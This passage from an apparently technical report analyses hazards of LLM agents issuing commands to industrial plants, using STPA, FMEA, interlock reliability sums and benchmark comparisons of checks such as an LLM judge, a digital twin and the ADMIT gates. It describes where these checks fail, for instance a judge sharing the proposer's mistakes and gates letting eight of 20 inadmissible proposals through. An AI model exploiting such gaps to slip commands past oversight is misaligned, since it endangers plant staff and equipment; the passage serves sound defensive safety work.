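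Vyas and Mercangöz blame the agent's corrections for the stop, and the flows suggest how those corrections emptied the drum. Less feed means less liquid leaving the reactor, less vapour rising through the column and less condensate reaching the drum. Once the condensate falls below the reflux, the drum drains even with the product flow at zero. A failed feed pump stops the plant through the same interlock, so the agent's feed cuts probably acted like a weaker version of that failure.

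Repairing the vent didn't reverse the agent's changes, because a feed target stays where the agent set it until someone moves it. An investigator looking for faults at the time of the stop would have found none. The pressure reading would also have been misleading, since the agent's actions were aimed at the reactor while the danger had moved to the drum.

The analyst should therefore treat each correction as a new disturbance and trace its effect on every liquid level it can change, including those that were normal when the agent acted. The trace should also cover what happens when the original fault ends, because a correction that was right for a restricted vent may be wrong once the vent works again.

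### Shared data and records

A wrong number stays just as wrong each time it is copied to another program, unlike heat, which disperses, or impure liquid, which can be diluted. Suppose four identical machines share a table containing the wrong tool offset from the earlier example. If each makes 1,000 parts an hour and the error takes four hours to find, 16,000 parts are in doubt, compared with 4,000 if only one machine had used the offset.

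How quickly an error spreads depends on when each program next reads the wrong value. Agents that share a live record get the error almost at once. For example, the agents of Köhle and colleagues all take the factory's state from one tracker, so a false report of a completed move could mislead every agent at its next decision. A machine that loads its settings only at the start of a shift may run correctly for hours after the wrong decision and begin making bad parts when the next shift starts.

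Comparing the value with another source helps only if that source is independent. Two dashboards that read the same database will show the same value even if it is wrong. Measuring a finished part is a better check on the offset because the measurement doesn't come from the table.

An error can also remain in the records after someone corrects the machine. If the bad parts passed inspection, the production history lists them as good. A team that later uses this history to train a quality-prediction model, or to choose a starting offset for a similar part, reintroduces the error. The trace for a data error is complete only when it lists every copy of the incorrect data.

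### From one station to the next

On a production line, each part carries its errors with it. Engineers describe this with a method called stream of variation, which *Deep Multistage Multi-Task Learning for Quality Prediction of Multistage Manufacturing Systems* summarises (2021) in two equations. With the usual letters, the main one is

x_k = A_k x_(k−1) + B_k u_k + w_k.

- x_k is the list of the part's deviations from its intended dimensions after station k.
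- x_(k−1) is the same list when the part arrives from the previous station.
- A_k describes how station k passes on the deviations it receives. For a single dimension, a value above 1 amplifies the error and a value between 0 and 1 damps it.
- u_k is what the station itself contributes, such as an error in its tool offset.
- B_k describes how strongly that contribution affects the part.
- w_k is everything the model leaves out, including random variation.

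The other equation, y_k = C_k x_k + v_k, covers inspection. Here y_k is what the inspectors measure, C_k selects which deviations they can measure, and v_k is the measurement error.

This invented example tracks one dimension at each of three stations. An agent sets the offset at station 1 wrong by 0.10 mm, so u_1 = 0.10, and B_1 = 1. The part arrives without error, the other two stations are set correctly, and w_k is zero.

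| Station | What it does | A_k | Deviation of the feature it makes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Drills a locating hole | Not needed | 0.10 mm |
| 2 | Positions the part by that hole and mills a slot | 1.5 | 0.15 mm |
| 3 | Finds the slot with a camera and drills the final hole | 0.4 | 0.06 mm |

Station 2 amplifies the error because the part pivots around a fixed pin, and the slot is 1.5 times as far from the pin as the hole. Station 3 reduces the error because its camera corrects 60% of the misplacement. Multiplying along the whole path gives 0.4 × 1.5 × 1 × 0.10 = 0.06 mm.

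If the tolerance is 0.10 mm and the inspectors measure only the final hole, every part passes even though its slot is out by 0.15 mm. The slot's deviation is still in the full list x_3 but is missing from y_3.

Random variation makes the choice of measurement matter even more. Suppose each station adds variation with a standard deviation of 0.02 mm. The slot's error is then about four times its standard deviation, so a single measurement would be strong evidence of a problem. The final hole's error is only about 2.4 times its standard deviation, and an inspector could reasonably attribute one such reading to chance.

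Suppose a second agent controls station 3. It finds that the final holes average 0.06 mm off and enters a correction of −0.06 mm. The measured error disappears, but the slot is still wrong. When someone later repairs the offset at station 1, the slot becomes correct and the final holes shift to −0.06 mm, because station 3 still applies its correction, as happened with the vent.

The model assumes that the effects are known and proportional to the error, which is no longer true if a part doesn't fit its fixture or a controller reaches the end of its range. *Deep Multistage Multi-Task Learning for Quality Prediction of Multistage Manufacturing Systems* instead treats the relationship between stations as nonlinear and learns it from data. This is more flexible, but an engineer can no longer work out from the fixture design how much an error will grow.

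The equation also counts stations, so it contains no times. Plants that make liquids may not record how long material takes to pass between stages. *Delay-Guided Attention for Quality Prediction in Multistage Manufacturing* (2026) cites some methods for liquid products that have no record of these times or of intermediate quality.

*AgentSoV* (2026) applies the same kind of model to groups of LLM agents. Each stage is an agent, and in one example the state tracks errors in retrieving information, reasoning and verification. If a web-browsing agent returns a wrong result, the model treats the error as a disturbance at that stage and estimates whether the next stage preserves, amplifies or suppresses it. This could help trace an error through a chain of diagnosis and planning agents before it reaches any equipment, but tracing it through the equipment would still require a separate model.

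### Schedules and buffers

A buffer is a stock of parts waiting between stations. It keeps the later station running when the earlier one stops, but it also delays the discovery of bad parts. The following figures are illustrative.

Take the three stations above, running at 1,000 parts an hour, with 1,500 parts waiting between each pair of stations. An inspector measures one part an hour at the end. The first bad part spends three hours in the two buffers and may then wait up to another hour for the next inspection. Ignoring the machining time,

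suspect parts = production rate × (time in buffers + inspection interval) = 1,000 × (3 + 1) = 4,000.

When the inspector finds the problem, 3,000 of those parts are still between the stations and up to 1,000 have gone past inspection. With buffers of 250 parts, the total would be 1,500, including 500 between the stations, but the next station could run for only 15 minutes after a stoppage instead of 90. Enlarging buffers to improve availability therefore makes an undetected quality error more expensive.

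This calculation assumes that parts leave each buffer in the order they entered. If workers take the newest pallet first, inspection may find the error sooner, but older bad parts can stay at the back of the stack for days. The suspect parts are then no longer a continuous run, so finding them all requires knowing which parts were on which pallet.

A long delay can also cause a second wrong decision. Suppose an agent corrects station 1 as soon as the inspector reports the error. The next three hourly measurements will still be bad, because they come from parts that were already in the buffers. If the agent concludes from them that its correction was too small, it will correct again and overshoot. The agent should wait until a part made after the change reaches inspection, or have someone measure a part at station 1.

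A scheduling error can grow when each supplier reacts to the orders it receives. Suppose a factory uses 100 units a week and keeps two weeks' worth in stock. Its scheduling agent wrongly forecasts 110 a week, so the factory orders 130 from its supplier, 110 to cover expected use and 20 to raise its stock. If the supplier follows the same rule and believes the increase is permanent, it orders 190 from its own supplier, which then orders 370. The forecast was 10 units too high, but the last order is 270 units above what the factory uses in a week. This growth in order swings is called the bullwhip effect.

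Smoothing the orders would reduce the swings, though it may not be the cheapest policy. *Factory-simulator* (2026), which presents an environment for testing manufacturing decisions, cites experiments with LLM agents in which the arrangement with the smallest bullwhip effect did not have the lowest cost. The paper argues that evaluating groups of LLM agents requires tracing consequences across the functions of a business. Its simulator can start a new run from a recorded history, so an analyst could change one order and compare what follows. That is hard in a real factory, where demand and breakdowns change at the same time.

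### A physical chain at a food plant

The traces so far end in scrap or a plant stop. In a 2026 case, the chain of events went further and broke equipment. Human attackers caused it by sabotaging the refrigeration system of an Israeli food producer, so the case is relevant here only for how the equipment behaved after the valves moved.

The system used carbon dioxide as its refrigerant. The liquid evaporated in the freezers, absorbing heat, and compressors then raised the pressure of the gas. The valves had to keep liquid out of the compressors, because liquid hardly compresses and can break them.

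Kaspersky ICS CERT's *APT and financial attacks on industrial organizations in Q2 2026* (2026), relaying findings from the incident-response company Profero, describes the sequence. The attackers switched the valves of the gas cooler and the refrigerant storage vessel (the receiver) to manual and fixed them open. They also opened the valves to the equipment being cooled. Refrigerant then circulated freely, and liquid carbon dioxide entered the compressors and destroyed them. Some carbon dioxide also escaped into the atmosphere.

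According to KJZZ's *A new cold war* (2026), an engineer smelled smoke from the industrial freezers and found broken compressors and spoiled food. By then, closing the valves could no longer save the compressors.

The replacements weren't identical to the originals, so the engineers had to rework much of the system and refill it with gas, which Kaspersky ICS CERT says took most of a week. Globes' *מתקפת הסייבר על סופרים באירופה החלה בכלל בישראל* reports that new compressors took a week and a half to arrive, though the two periods may describe different parts of the repair. Either way, an analyst who traced the valve command only as far as the compressor would miss most of the lost production, which depended on spare parts.

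Globes also reports that the attackers used AI tools, but none of these accounts describes an AI agent choosing the valve positions. The same physical events would follow if an authorised agent opened the valves by mistake. An agent that can only change a temperature target could cause them far less easily than one that can switch valves to manual control.

### A tracing procedure

The analyst starts with one command and the state of the plant when the agent sends it. For each effect, the trace records five things:

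1. **Next equipment.** Which vessel, machine, controller or program receives the changed flow, heat, part or value? If there are several, each needs its own branch.
2. **Delay.** How long does the effect take to arrive? For a tank this is the distance to the limit divided by the net flow, and for a line it is the number of waiting parts divided by the production rate.
3. **Limit reached.** Which alarm, interlock, tolerance or damage limit comes first, and does a controller run out of range before that?
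4. **Who would notice.** Which person or program would see a sign, on which instrument, and does that instrument depend on the same error?
5. **Last moment to reverse.** Until when would undoing the command still prevent the next effect, allowing for the time the reversal itself needs?

The analyst stops following a branch when the effect has become too small to reach any limit, or after counting the final loss, including repair and restart. The analyst also traces the effects of doing nothing, to get a baseline. In the drum leak, doing nothing leads to a stop after 36 minutes.

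The trace below follows the effects of the agent's wrong set point in the drum leak. It assumes that a crew can close off the leak 30 minutes after it starts and that the agent's command takes effect almost at once.

| Effect | Next equipment | Delay | Limit reached | Who would notice | Last moment to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The controller keeps the product flowing | Product valve | About 1 minute | None | An operator who compares the product flow with the falling level | About 5 minutes after the leak starts |
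| The drum empties | Reflux drum | About 12 minutes | Low interlock at 10.59 kmol | An operator, if a low-level alarm comes on | Same 5 minutes, because the crew needs the liquid to last |
| The interlock acts | Feed, reactor, column and drum | Almost none | Plant stop | Everyone in the control room | Too late; the plant has to restart |

The five minutes come from the drum balance. Even with the product flow at zero, the drum loses 13.4 kmol in 30 minutes, which leaves about 6.2 kmol to spare. The product flow removes 1.22 kmol a minute, so the spare liquid lasts about five minutes. Every further minute with the wrong set point shortens the drum's remaining time by almost three minutes.

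After five minutes the drum still holds about 22 kmol, more than twice the level at which the interlock acts. An agent may set the level as low as 16 kmol, so a low-level alarm at 22 kmol would go off during permitted operation. Someone who waits for an alarm below 16 kmol will be too late to save production by restoring the set point. A more useful warning is a product flow that stays high while the level falls, and both readings are available within the first few minutes.

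## Analysing the hazards of an agent's decisions

The drum-leak trace started from a command that the analyst already knew was wrong. In a hazard analysis, the analyst looks for such commands before an agent sends them. The analyst can use the list of failure modes to find possible reasons an agent might send a bad command, and the traces to see what would follow and how long anyone would have to reverse the command.

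### Parts, deviations and commands

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst asks how each part or function can fail and predicts the effect on the rest of the plant. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) describes FMEA as bottom-up and lists it among the risk-management methods that could suit LLM systems. An FMEA table for the reflux drum would have rows for a level sensor that reads too high and a product valve that sticks open, among others.

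A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) starts from deviations. A team takes one section of the plant at a time and combines guide words such as "more", "less" and "no" with quantities such as flow, level and temperature. For "more flow" in the product line, the team asks what could increase the flow, what would happen next and what would stop it. A team that knows about the agent could well list "agent lowers the level set point" as a cause.

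System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts from the losses that people want to prevent and works towards the commands that could cause them. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, divide it into four steps:

1. Define the losses and the hazards that lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure: who commands what, and what feedback comes back.
3. Find the circumstances in which each command would be hazardous.
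4. Explain how each hazardous command could come about.

In the drum's control structure, commands pass down from the operator through the agent and the level controller to the product valve, and level and flow readings pass back up.

### STPA on one command

The command here is "lower the drum level set point", and the plant is the simulated one from *OperAItor*. Vyas and Mercangöz chose the plant's interlock limits for their benchmark, not through a HAZOP, so the numbers below only illustrate the method.

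A loss is anything that the people with a stake in the plant find unacceptable. The losses here are injury, damaged equipment and lost production.

A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss under worst-case conditions. Here, the hazard is a drum section holding less than 10.59 kmol or more than 45.37 kmol of liquid. With too little liquid, the pumps can run dry, which may destroy a seal and release flammable acetone. With too much, liquid can back up into the condenser and raise the column's pressure. If the interlock works, it prevents both, but the plant still loses production.

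Leveson and Thomas advise against naming a cause in the hazard, because "the level sensor fails" would limit the search to sensors.

| Kind | Unsafe control action | Causal scenario | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not given | The agent leaves the set point at 40 kmol when operators are about to close the product line for ten minutes | The maintenance schedule never reaches the agent | The agent must lower the set point to 28 kmol or less before a planned closure |
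| Given | The agent lowers the set point while the drum is leaking | No instrument measures the leak, so the agent lowers the target to match a level it can't explain | The agent must not lower the set point while the level is below it and falling |
| Mistimed | The agent lowers the set point only two minutes before the product line closes | The command waits for an operator's approval | The agent's command must take effect at least ten minutes before the closure, or operators must postpone the closure |
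| Held too long | The agent leaves the set point at 16 kmol after the product line has reopened | The software prompts the agent only when a new fault appears | The agent must restore the normal set point within 15 minutes of the reopening |

According to the drum balance, a ten-minute closure raises the level by about 12 kmol, which takes it past the high interlock if the drum starts at 40 kmol but not if it starts at 28 kmol. The level loop took 8 minutes to settle in Vyas and Mercangöz's step test, so two minutes' notice is too short and ten minutes leaves some margin. At 16 kmol, the drum can lose only 5.4 kmol before the low interlock acts, compared with 17.4 kmol when it starts at 28 kmol.

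Each entry has to include the circumstances, as the first two rows show. Lowering the set point before a planned closure prevents a stop, but lowering it during a leak hastens one, so a rule that always allowed or always blocked the command would be wrong in one of the two cases.

The entry must also describe the plant's true state. An entry such as "The agent lowers the set point when it wrongly believes the drum is too full" mixes the unsafe action with one of its causes, so the analyst could overlook other causes, such as an agent that has detected the leak and still lowers the set point.

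Leveson and Thomas apply the fourth kind only to commands that last for a time, such as holding down a brake. A set-point change is a single message, although its effect lasts. A strict analyst would therefore treat "restore the set point" as a separate command and record that the agent gave it too late, but the table includes the problem either way.

One scenario per row is not enough, because a good command can also fail on its way to the plant. For example, the agent may correctly raise the set point during a leak while the product valve sticks open. *Developing STPA Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) sorts scenarios into four classes by which part of the control loop goes wrong. For the drum, the analyst would look for a bad decision based on good readings, a misleading reading, a command that never reaches the valve, and a drum that doesn't respond as expected.

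The low interlock would act in the situation described in the second row, but Leveson and Thomas would still keep the row. STPA assumes the worst case, in which a safeguard may not work, and nobody would deliberately design an agent to depend on the interlock.

### What a table of components would miss

An FMEA of the same equipment might look like this.

| Component | Failure | Effect | What limits the harm |
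|---|---|---|---|
| Drum | Leaks 100 kmol/h | Plant stops after 36 minutes | A crew closes off the leak within 30 minutes |
| Level sensor | Reads too high | Controller withdraws too much product | Low interlock, if it has its own sensor |
| Product valve | Sticks open | Drum drains during any shortage of condensate | Low interlock |
| Agent | Stops responding | Set point stays where it is | Operator |

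According to the first row, the crew has six minutes to spare. But if the agent lowers the set point during the leak, the plant stops after about 13 minutes, when the crew is less than halfway through the job. The sensor, the controller, the valve and the agent's software all work as specified. The drum is the only component that has failed, and the table already has a row for it, but that row overstates the available time almost threefold.

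An FMEA of functions could list "too low" as a failure of "choose the level set point", but analysts usually assess one failure at a time, and a set point of 16 kmol does no harm on its own. A HAZOP team would have the same difficulty if it considered "more product flow" and "leak" separately. STPA makes the combination easier to find because analysts have to state in every entry when the command is unsafe.

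Leveson and Thomas go further, writing that in every comparison STPA found all the causes that the older methods found and many others, at lower cost. They developed or teach the method, and the handbook refers readers to workshop presentations for the evidence. They also write that the four kinds of unsafe control action are provably complete. This applies only to the categories, and analysts still have to think of specific cases such as the leak.

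STPA has gaps too. Leveson and Thomas acknowledge that a control structure usually leaves out physical proximity, such as a hot pipe beside the drum or the path a fire would take. STPA also doesn't estimate how often hazardous events occur. A plant that already has a HAZOP should therefore keep it and use STPA for the agent's commands.

### How often the interlock would have to act

The following figures are invented to show how an agent changes the load on an interlock. Suppose an agent makes 20 set-point changes a day, or 7,300 a year, and 1 in 1,000 is hazardous enough to activate the interlock if nothing else catches it. The demand rate, which is how often per year the interlock has to act, is then

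7,300 × 1/1,000 = 7.3.

If the interlock fails on 1 demand in 100, the expected number of accidents is

7.3 × 1/100 = 0.073 a year,

or one in about 14 years. Suppose that before the agent arrived, the interlock had to act once in ten years. The same sum gives 0.1 × 1/100 = 0.001 accidents a year, or one in 1,000 years. The accident rate has risen 73-fold, although nobody has touched the interlock. To bring the demand rate back down, the agent could make only one hazardous change in 73,000.

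Even when the interlock works, each activation in this example stops the plant. At the $20,000 per stop that Vyas and Mercangöz assume, 7.3 stops a year cost $146,000.

In the calculation, the interlock also operates outside the conditions in which engineers normally use a figure like "1 in 100". IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety functions, classes a function as low-demand mode if it has to act no more than once a year, and as high-demand mode if it has to act more often (Intertek, *How End-Product Applications and Standard Requirements Determine Functional Safety*, 2026).

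The boundary matters because the probability of failure on demand is usually an average over time. Suppose hidden faults disable the interlock 0.02 times a year, and technicians test it once a year. A fault stays hidden for half a year on average, so the interlock is out of action 0.02 × 0.5 = 1% of the time, which is the "1 in 100".

If demands on the interlock come once in ten years, the yearly test usually finds a fault before the next demand. At 7.3 demands a year, the next one comes after about seven weeks, usually before the test, and causes an accident. If technicians then repair the interlock, another accident requires a new fault, so accidents can't happen more often than faults do, which is 0.02 times a year. Analog Devices, a chipmaker, explains this limit in an engineer's blog.

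The multiplication thus overstates the risk for this interlock. If demands come at random times, and allowing for the faults that the yearly test catches, the expected rate is about 0.017 accidents a year instead of 0.073. That is still 17 times the old rate. But 0.073 would be right if the cause of failure arose separately at each demand, for example if the valve closed too slowly for one disturbance in a hundred. An analyst therefore has to find out where the "1 in 100" comes from.

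Engineers can instead describe a high-demand function by its rate of dangerous failures per hour, and the choice of measure can change what a plant has to buy. Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee (2025), in *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs)*, point out that IEC 61511, the process-industry standard, allows both measures in high-demand mode without explaining how to choose between them.

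Suppose the plant's operators want to get back to 0.001 accidents a year at 7.3 demands a year. The standards grade safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4, with 4 the most reliable.

| Measure | What the interlock must achieve | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of failure on demand | 1 failure in 7,300 demands | SIL 3 |
| Dangerous failures per hour | About 1 in 9 million hours | SIL 2 |

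By the first measure, technicians could in theory meet the target with the existing equipment if they tested it every five days. Lundteigen and colleagues get similar results for a drum that collects gas before it is burned off. Their example needs 3.6 tests a year at two demands a year, rising to 36 at 20 demands. They warn that testing this often wears out the equipment and suggest giving some credit for demands on which the function worked.

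High-demand mode can also require more hardware. IEC 61511 requires a SIL 2 function to keep working after one hardware fault in high-demand mode, but not in low-demand mode. Adding an agent could therefore force a plant to install a second sensor or valve, even if the agent never touches the interlock.

### When the agent and the interlock share a sensor

Multiplying the two rates assumes that the interlock is no more likely to fail when the agent makes a mistake than at any other time, which does not hold if the agent and the interlock share a sensor.

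Suppose the drum's only level sensor sticks at 30 kmol. The agent lowers the set point to 25, and the controller withdraws more and more product because the reading never falls. The drum empties, and the interlock doesn't act because it uses the same sensor that misled the agent.

If 1 in 100 of the agent's hazardous changes happened in this way, and the interlock failed every time, the sum would become

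7.3 × (0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.01) = 0.145 accidents a year.

That is twice the earlier 0.073. If the share were 1 in 10, the result would be about 0.8 a year. So a small overlap between the causes can matter more than the interlock's own reliability.

The simulated acetone plant can't show this effect, because its interlocks act on the true state of the process. An analyst who applies its results to a real plant has to check separately which instruments, power supplies and data the agent and the interlock share. If the same technician miscalibrated two separate sensors, the effect would be similar.

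Leveson and Thomas describe two lithium-ion aircraft batteries that malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013, although the manufacturer had estimated that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours. A ventilation system was supposed to remove the smoke by operating valves, but the malfunction also shut down the unit that powered the system, so the valves couldn't move.

Part 6 of IEC 61508 (IEC, 2010) includes a method for quantifying hardware failures with a common cause, but it wouldn't give the chance that an agent misjudges a drum in the same circumstances where the interlock is weak.

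### Whether an agent has an error rate

The 1 in 1,000 is the least certain number in the calculation. Leveson and Thomas argue that failure probabilities make sense only for random events, and that software and people don't fail at random. A flawed program will fail every time the circumstances that trigger its flaw occur.

The circumstances can be random, though. If a plant's faults and disturbances keep occurring in similar proportions, a given version of an agent will make hazardous decisions at an average rate that engineers can estimate. The argument is about whether the proportions and the agent stay the same for long enough.

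The hazards of an agent's decisions are harder to analyse when its errors cluster in particular situations. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multi-Sensor Physical Hazard Assessment* (Iqbal, 2026) tested five LLMs on 60 scenarios with sensor readings. When one sensor exceeded its limit, the models were almost always right, scoring between 0.975 and 1. When several readings were high at once but each was below its limit, the models gave no precautionary warning. The models were older ones, such as GPT-4o, and the scenarios were written tests, so the scores themselves are weak evidence of how a current agent would perform in a plant.

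Such clustering can make an average error rate misleading. Suppose, as an invented example, that an agent gets 1% of single-sensor situations wrong and 90% of those with several high readings. If situations with several high readings make up 1% of its work, its overall error rate is about 1.9%. If a hot summer raises that share to 20%, the rate rises to about 19%, even though the agent hasn't changed. An average from quiet months could therefore be far too low for the disturbances in which the interlock matters most.

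The agent may change as well. A new model version can correct old mistakes and introduce others, so the old error rate no longer applies. Changes to the agent's prompt, tools or permissions raise the same problem. A plant may not know that the model has changed. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) warn in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* that the models they used through an online service could change without notice.

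Giving a rate as a range is more honest than giving a single figure. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) uses imprecise probabilities, which put bounds on a rate. Trials can narrow the range for one version of an agent under test conditions, but an analyst still has to decide how closely those conditions resemble the plant's.

With the interlock calculation, a plant can rely less on the estimate of the agent's error rate. If hidden hardware faults disable the interlock 0.02 times a year, and the interlock shares nothing with the agent, accidents stay at or below 0.02 a year however often the agent is wrong. A plant that can accept that figure can judge the accident risk without knowing whether the agent's error rate is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100, though it still needs the rate to predict how often production will stop.

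### Applying STPA to LLM tools

In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) adapted STPA to an agent that resolves calendar clashes. In their example, a user books a medical appointment, and the agent moves a work meeting to make room, then reveals the reason for the appointment in an email to colleagues. The loss results from the combination of tools, even though each one works properly.

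The researchers used losses like this one to derive rules that a program outside the agent could enforce. For instance, the agent must not email private details to someone who isn't entitled to them, and it must notify every participant after changing an event. A plant could write rules like the second for its equipment, such as requiring a flow reading after every pump start.

The researchers then used Alloy, a tool that searches a formal model for ways to break its rules. It quickly found leaks of private data when the rules were absent, but found none with the rules in place, in any sequence of steps up to a set length. The result covers a simplified model of the agent and assumes that every piece of data is labelled correctly. Doshi and colleagues had not yet built the program that would intercept the commands. They suggest that agents may need very limited autonomy in safety-critical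 work, or may not belong there at all.

Other researchers have used STPA to study how people could lose control of advanced AI. Two examples are *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), which describes such uses as recent, and *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025). Neither is about decisions in a plant.

### Having LLMs carry out the analysis

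STPA takes a lot of work. In the acetone plant, an agent can raise or lower eight set points and the feed rate, and start five standby pumps. These 23 commands produce 92 cells in a table of unsafe control actions, and one cell can hold several entries. Researchers have therefore tried giving the job to LLMs.

*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) reports that LLMs were effective at working through a checklist of ways a command can go wrong, leaving practitioners to review the results. In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025), human reviewers judged 39 of 50 unsafe control actions written by an LLM to be correct and useful, six to be correct but useless, and five to be wrong. Of 50 causal scenarios, they judged 49 to be correct and useful.

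These scores probably overstate the model's ability. The test case came from the *STPA Handbook*, which may have been in the model's training data. In the proposed procedure, an engineer also reviews the unsafe control actions before the model writes scenarios, which should make the scenarios easier to write. The scores count only how many of the model's entries were good, so they don't reflect the hazards it missed.

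In a tool by Tetteh and colleagues, ordinary code creates a slot for every combination of controller, command and kind of unsafe control action. The LLM has to fill each slot or explain why it doesn't apply. This stops it from skipping a kind of unsafe control action, but it can still fill a slot badly or leave a command out of the control structure.

They ran the tool with five models on an automatic braking system, an infusion pump and a drone's landing controller. GPT-4o listed an average of 45 unsafe control actions per system, and Claude Sonnet 4 listed 183. Either one analysis missed a lot or the other was heavily padded, and we can't tell which from the counts. Eight of DeepSeek-V3's answers were cut short, and the tool recorded them as "not applicable". It logged the reason, but a reader who saw only the table could mistake a missing answer for a safe command.

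The researchers also applied STPA to the tool itself and found hazards such as unlogged model calls and reports issued with unresolved errors. Detailed instructions for the analysis raised the tool's average score on 20 tricky requests from 1.03 to 1.85 out of 2, while a general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest made almost no difference. The researchers wrote the scoring rules themselves, and no practising safety engineers have independently scored the analyses.

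A tougher test would use designs that later had accidents. Leveson and Thomas report that some comparisons of STPA with older methods did this with human analysts who didn't know about the accidents. An LLM would have to be tested on an accident it couldn't have read about, such as an unpublished near miss from the plant's own records.

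## Choosing checks between the decision and the machine

A hazard analysis produces constraints, such as "the agent must not lower the drum's set point while the level is below it and falling". A constraint helps only if a person or a program checks each command against it before the command reaches the equipment. This check, called action validation, can take several forms, and each misses different mistakes.

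| Check | What it can catch | What it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Command limits | Unknown equipment, set points outside the permitted range | A permitted command that is wrong for the situation |
| Deterministic rules | Missing authority, missing evidence, skipped steps | Harm that nobody wrote a rule for |
| Simulation in a digital twin | Physical harm within the simulated period | Later harm, and harm from faults missing in the twin |
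| A second LLM as judge | Some errors of reasoning | Errors that both models make |
| Human approval | Problems the operator knows about or has time to find | Plausible proposals that the operator approves in a hurry |
| Independent interlock | Any command that drives a measurement past its limit | Scrap, slow damage and the cost of the stop itself |

The interlock is the only one that acts after the command has gone out.

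### Limits, a second model and a simulation

Vyas and Mercangöz compared five set-ups on their simulated acetone plant. All five started with command limits in software, which rejected any proposal that named unknown equipment or asked for a set point outside its range. The first set-up had no further check.

Limits are useful even when an agent reasons badly. Du and Chan propose treating an LLM's error as a disturbance that a stable controller has to withstand, provided the error stays within a known bound. The drum's permitted range of 16 to 40 kmol limits the error in the agent's set point to at most 24 kmol. But a bounded error can still stop a plant, as the drum leak showed.

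The second set-up added an LLM judge, which received the proposal, the plant's readings and the diagnosis. It used written criteria to assess whether the action addressed the suspected fault, kept the process away from its protective limits and was proportionate. The judge was the same model that had written the proposal, so both calls could make the same mistake. For example, a model that proposes more reflux for a draining drum may well approve that action when reviewing it.

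In the third set-up, software copied the plant's state into a digital twin and simulated the next 30 minutes. A proposal passed if it brought the plant back to acceptable conditions for at least two minutes without crossing a protective limit or causing a new high-priority alarm. The test was strict, and when GPT-5 nano could make repeated decisions, its first proposal passed only 3% of the time. The agent had up to four attempts per decision. If none passed, the software sent the proposal with the best predicted result, if that was better than doing nothing.

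This twin was an exact copy of the simulated plant, including every active fault. A real plant's twin would include the drum leak only if someone or some program had identified it. Otherwise, the twin would show the drum settling safely at its lower set point, because its calculation would leave out the 100 kmol/h of escaping liquid.

A simulation can also miss a failure by ending too early. If nobody acts on the leak, the plant stops after 36 minutes. A 30-minute simulation that starts within the first six minutes would end before the stop and make inaction look safe.

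### The ADMIT gates

The last two set-ups used rules from a framework called ADMIT, short for Admissible Decisions for Machine Interventions. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) presents it as a way to evaluate an agent's proposals offline. Vyas and Mercangöz made it a check that runs before each command.

The agent has to fill in a record for each action, and software tests the record at a series of gates. For the command "start the spare reflux pump", the gates work like this:

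1. **T0, record integrity.** The record must be complete and refer to things that exist.
2. **T1, evidence.** The record must cite entries in a trusted log, such as the stopped duty pump. A diagnosis written by an LLM doesn't count as evidence.
3. **T2, hazard.** The record must name the hazard that the action addresses, which here is the column running out of liquid.
4. **T3, admissibility.** The agent must have authority for this command in the plant's current mode, and the record must show the required steps in the right order.
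5. **T4, consequences.** Software simulates 30 minutes with the action and 30 minutes without it. It rejects the action if the simulation crosses a protective limit, or if the action lowers the smallest safety margin by more than 0.2 compared with doing nothing.

The required checks depend on the command. Before a set-point change, the controller must be in automatic operation and its measurement must be verified. Opening the reactor's emergency vent also requires evidence about the pressure and a recovery plan. One set-up used checks T0 to T3, which need no simulation, and the other added T4.

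For an upper limit, the safety margin in T4 is

margin = (limit − value) / (limit − normal value),

so it is 1 in normal operation and 0 at the limit. Suppose an agent wants to raise the drum's level from its normal 30.2 kmol to 40. The high interlock acts at 45.37 kmol, so the margin falls to (45.37 − 40) / (45.37 − 30.2) = 0.35. That is a loss of 0.65, and T4 would reject the change. Command limits alone would allow it.

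An action must pass every gate before Misra and colleagues calculate its overall score, because a high score in one area could otherwise hide a failure in another. T3, which covers authority, has a weight of 0.20 in their formula, so without this rule an unauthorized action could still score 0.80 out of 1.

An action can pass T0 to T3 and still do harm. Suppose the agent proposes lowering the leaking drum's set point. Its record is complete, cites the falling level from the trusted log, and names low drum level as the hazard. The agent has authority to change the set point, the controller is in automatic operation, and the change is easy to undo. But none of these tests compares the liquid entering the drum with the liquid leaving it.

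T4 would catch the mistake, because the drum reaches its low interlock after about 13 minutes. The constraint at the start of this section would catch it too, and it needs two readings instead of a simulation. Constraints from a hazard analysis are therefore worth adding to the rules, though they cover only the hazards the analysts found.

The gates can also block a good command because of faults in its record. In the comparison, they often rejected proposals because the record left out a procedural step or cited evidence that wasn't in the log. In a separate test, Vyas and Mercangöz submitted a deliberately inadmissible proposal in each of 20 cases. The gates blocked 12 and let eight through.

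### Five set-ups in 500 runs

The comparison tested four models on the 20 fault scenarios described earlier, 18 of which ended in a plant stop without an agent. GPT-5 nano ran in two campaigns. In the first, it could make a new decision every five minutes, and in the second, the software prompted it for a decision only when something new happened. The other three models ran only in the second campaign. Each of the five rows below covers 100 runs (five set-ups in each of the 20 scenarios), for a total of 500.

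Each cell gives the number of plant stops out of 20, followed by the average time per decision.

| Model | Command limits only | LLM judge | Digital twin | Rules (T0–T3) | Rules and simulation (T0–T4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, repeated decisions | 9 (21 s) | 11 (29 s) | 5 (167 s) | 5 (42 s) | 6 (143 s) |
| GPT-5 nano, decisions on new events | 7 (8 s) | 6 (20 s) | 7 (118 s) | 5 (28 s) | 7 (99 s) |
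| Qwen3 8B | 7 (66 s) | 7 (96 s) | 7 (336 s) | 8 (219 s) | 7 (398 s) |
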